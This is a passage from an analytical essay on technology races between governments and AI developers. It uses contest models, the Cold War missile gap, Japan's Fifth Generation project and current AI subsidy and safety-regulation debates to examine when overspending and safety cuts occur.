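| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In all three cases, the risk is lowest when the teams are ignorant. Whether public knowledge is safer than private knowledge depends on how hostile the teams are and how much skill matters. Adding teams usually increases the risk. In the middle row, going from two teams to five would raise it from 42 to 67 per cent when knowledge is public.

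Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' capabilities minus their safety levels, state 1 wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁)/[exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. When *m* is zero, the winner is random, and when it is very large, the state with the higher score almost always wins.

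More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more. Learning about the rival can reduce the danger if states discover a wide gap between them and compete less, or increase it if they discover they are close and cut safety to get ahead. In the main simulation, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster with its own tests, since each state then benefits less from its own caution.

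The history of the atomic bomb fits the claim about decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results. Once the estimates had narrowed, the United States spent heavily and went ahead with a test despite fears that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown to be improbable. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

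Emery-Xu and colleagues hold each government's budget fixed, so their results concern how governments divide money between speed and safety. These results can't show that a misinformed government spends more in total.

An experiment gives some support to the idea that laggards take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. The contest model predicts that a distant laggard gives up, but in that model catching up costs money, while in the experiment a laggard could catch up by accepting danger. Officials who answer to voters or a ruling party may behave differently from people playing a game.

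### The missile gap

A well-documented case of a mistaken belief about a rival's technology concerns intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet Union tested one in 1957 and launched the first satellite a few weeks later. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", which he later acknowledged was a bluff, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. Time's *Atlas at the Gap* reports that the US defence secretary expected the Soviets to have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. The Air Force considered a proposal to increase the planned American force from 200 missiles to 400, at a cost of about $2.5 billion.

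The United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* forecast a large Soviet force, although American intelligence agencies saw no sign of a crash programme. The agencies cut their figures sharply in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), after new evidence let them identify missile sites. Air Force intelligence disagreed both times.

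| Estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate, majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Earlier estimate, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| September 1961, majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |

Even the lowest of these figures was too high. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviets actually had 4 missiles in 1961, while the Americans had 40. The Soviets had apparently decided to build few of their bulky early missiles and wait for a better design.

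President Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap. In his March 1961 *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget* (Kennedy, 1961), he asked for an extra $650 million of defence spending in the next fiscal year. He wanted ten more submarines with Polaris missiles, making 29 in all, and twice the production capacity for Minuteman, a new land-based missile.

The mistaken estimates do not explain all of this. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled in an interview at the National Security Archive that he needed only about three weeks to learn that the gap did not exist. Later in 1961, his *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967* put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers but still proposed $31.3 billion for American strategic forces over five years. This would pay for 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles by 1967.

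McNamara was planning for the force that the Soviets might have later. He expected them to have 200 to 400 ICBMs in mid-1964, while the Air Force's most pessimistic forecast was about 850. A later American estimate, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, put the number of Soviet launchers at 205 to 235, at the bottom of McNamara's range. His plan gave the United States about 850 ICBMs by mid-1964, enough to match even the Air Force's forecast and about four times the later estimate.

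Spending on strategic nuclear weapons fell soon afterwards, from $9.5 billion in 1962 to $9.0 billion in 1963 and $7.8 billion in 1964, according to Johnson's *Answers to your Questions on Nuclear Expenditures*. But McNamara had already planned a similar decline, so the fall does not show that better intelligence saved money.

The clearest saving was money that McNamara refused to spend. The Air Force and Navy wanted $9.7 billion more than he proposed over the five years, including 2,300 fixed Minuteman missiles instead of 900. He calculated that, under middling assumptions about a war in 1967, either force would destroy 79 per cent of Soviet urban industry. The larger force would destroy 25 per cent of well-protected missile sites instead of 7 per cent, but McNamara judged that this gain was not worth the money.

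By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris launchers. McNamara (1967), in *Mutual Deterrence*, said that its alert forces carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The force was more than five times that size, but he also said that security meant preparing for a "worst plausible case". In the most pessimistic case in his 1961 plan, only 15 per cent of alert weapons would have reached their targets. That would be about 330 of the 2,200, fewer than the 400 needed. Whether the United States overbuilt therefore depends on how much weight its government should have given to a case that McNamara considered unlikely.

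### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Western governments feared Japan as a commercial rival in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take over the computer industry.

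Britain responded with the Alvey programme, which cost about £350 million over five years, with around £200 million coming from the government. The US Defense Department started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over a decade. That was more than twice as much as Japan spent on the project that had helped to provoke it, which cost roughly 54 billion yen, or $400 million.

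The Japanese engineers built working parallel machines, but hardly anyone bought them. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that specialised ones lost their advantage. The American programme did not produce the machine intelligence its planners had hoped for, though it supported useful work on parallel computing and speech recognition. Alvey brought British universities and companies closer together but did not make British computer makers competitive.

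Western officials misjudged the value of the Japanese approach more than its budget, which was public. The same mistake could easily recur in AI, where an accurate count of a rival's chips would not show whether its research will succeed. Still, the US military wanted computers for autonomous vehicles and battle planning regardless of what Japan did, so only part of the $1 billion was a response to the Japanese project. The response also cost far less than the missile programme and produced trained researchers.

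### The costs today

Chinese local governments have wasted money on data centres. Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that they raced to meet regional targets, often without considering the electricity grid, the supply of renewable power or whether anyone needed the computing.

Local officials were trying to meet domestic targets, so this waste doesn't show that Beijing overestimated the United States. A country can also overspend and still lack the capacity it needs. Suppose it needs 80 working units of data centre capacity and spends enough to build 100, but 30 stand idle. It has paid for 20 more units than it needed and is still 10 short.

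Subsidy competition can be costly even if nobody is mistaken. In the contest model with equal countries, each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning, but the odds would be the same if each spent 10. Better information wouldn't reduce this spending. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, warn that countries' tendency to follow each other's subsidies could leave all of them worse off. They find that subsidised companies invest more for years, but that the gains in output and productivity fade quickly and sometimes reverse. They estimate that general reforms of institutions and regulation can raise output in inefficient industries by up to 10 per cent, five times as much as industrial policy does.

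Politicians and companies also use the race as an argument against safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China. The ban did not become law. In its advice on the government's AI plan that year, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

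Abiri argues that the sacrifice gains very little, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research could reply that a lead of a few months might be decisive, but that would also make neglecting safety during those months more dangerous.

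Despite the race, Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in late September 2026 to safety controls and audits under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

### The case for spending before the facts are clear

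A government that waits for certainty before spending may fall too far behind to catch up, because chip factories take years to build and self-improving AI could make a lead permanent. Spending too much is easier to correct, because the government can usually cut its budget later.

Some spending that looks excessive afterwards was sensible at the time. Suppose the government in the contest model thinks its rival is equally likely to have 10 or 25 units. Its best choice is to spend 23. If the rival turns out to have 10, the government has spent 1.4 more than it would have with full information. This counts as an overreaction under the definition, even though the government made no error of judgement.

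Kennedy used this argument in 1961 when he asked Congress to "adopt an insurance philosophy" because nobody knew what rivals could do or which technologies would succeed. He wanted production capacity that the United States might never use, so that it could expand its forces faster if it had to.

Some economists think China invests too little in AI. A July 2026 article in Caixin Global argues that much of AI's economic benefit goes to people other than its developers, so private investors spend less than would be best for society. In the United States, enthusiastic stock market investors make up for this by financing companies that lose money. Chinese investors are more cautious, a weak economy has lowered expected profits, and export controls make the best chips hard to buy. The article concludes that the Chinese state should pay for more computing centres and accept some inefficiency and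 duplication, because falling permanently behind would be worse.

If this is right, extra Chinese spending after an export control could correct an existing shortage of investment. The argument would hold even if China had no rival. But it supports spending on useful computing power, not necessarily on Chinese chips. It also doesn't justify idle data centres, which have no benefits to spread.

### Remedies

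Independent estimates of a rival's capability can prevent some mistakes. During the missile gap, the Air Force produced the highest forecasts of Soviet missile numbers and stood to receive much of the money for American missiles, though McNamara did not think it was deliberately lying. Satellite photographs narrowed the range of opinion from August 1960, but according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, conclusive evidence arrived only in late 1961. Agencies that defend their past estimates have interests too. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) maintained that official estimates had contributed to the crisis but not caused it, and put more blame on Soviet successes and on public comparisons of forecast Soviet forces with American plans.

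For AI, the most useful estimates would come from people whose budgets do not depend on the answer, and would be ranges instead of single numbers. The ranges can be wide. The top of ChinaTalk's range for smuggled chips is about seven times the bottom. Satellites can help find large data centres, but photographs of a building don't show how good the models inside it are.

Releasing money in stages makes it less important to be right at the start. McNamara expanded Minuteman production capacity to more than 60 missiles a month and counted on ordering more if the Soviets built faster than he expected. New missiles would then take about 26 months.

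An invented example shows when spending in stages is cheaper on average. A government can either build a whole programme now for 100, or spend 20 on preparations and another 90 only if it turns out to need the programme. If it does need it, the delay costs a further 70. If *p* is the probability of needing the programme, staging costs 20 + 160*p* on average, which is less than 100 when *p* is below 50 per cent. If the delay would cost 310, because the rival would gain a lasting lead, staging is cheaper only when *p* is below 20 per cent.

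Funding in stages therefore suits data centres better than chip factories. A government can approve a second data centre once customers have filled the first, but it can't quickly buy the experience that engineers gain in a factory. For chips, it could pay early for research, training and a trial production line, then fund full-scale factories once yields reach a set level.

Governments could also disclose more to each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented the missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. But Khrushchev gained prestige from bluffing that it had more, and the truth would have exposed his country's weakness. Chinese officials who announce very large AI plans may have similar reasons not to publish their actual spending. If Kot is right, Washington also might not believe a Chinese promise that a data centre is purely civilian.

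In both information models, the danger depends on the gap that the rivals discover, so even honest disclosure could make a race worse if it showed that they were close. The United States has perhaps seven times as much compute as China, but its best AI models are only months ahead. Sharing figures on compute might reassure Americans that they can be more cautious, while sharing test results for unreleased models might have the opposite effect.

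Disclosure about safety alone may not slow anyone down. Gan models three competing companies, rather than governments, as AI advances from automating software engineering for AI research to outperforming top human scientists. The companies get through this period in 18 months, but a common limit on the share of compute used for research would stretch it to 69 months. The limit lowers the probability of catastrophe from an assumed 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent. Making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety, without limiting speed, lowers it only to 53.6 per cent. In the model, restraint by one company also achieves much less than a common limit, because its rivals slow down only partly.
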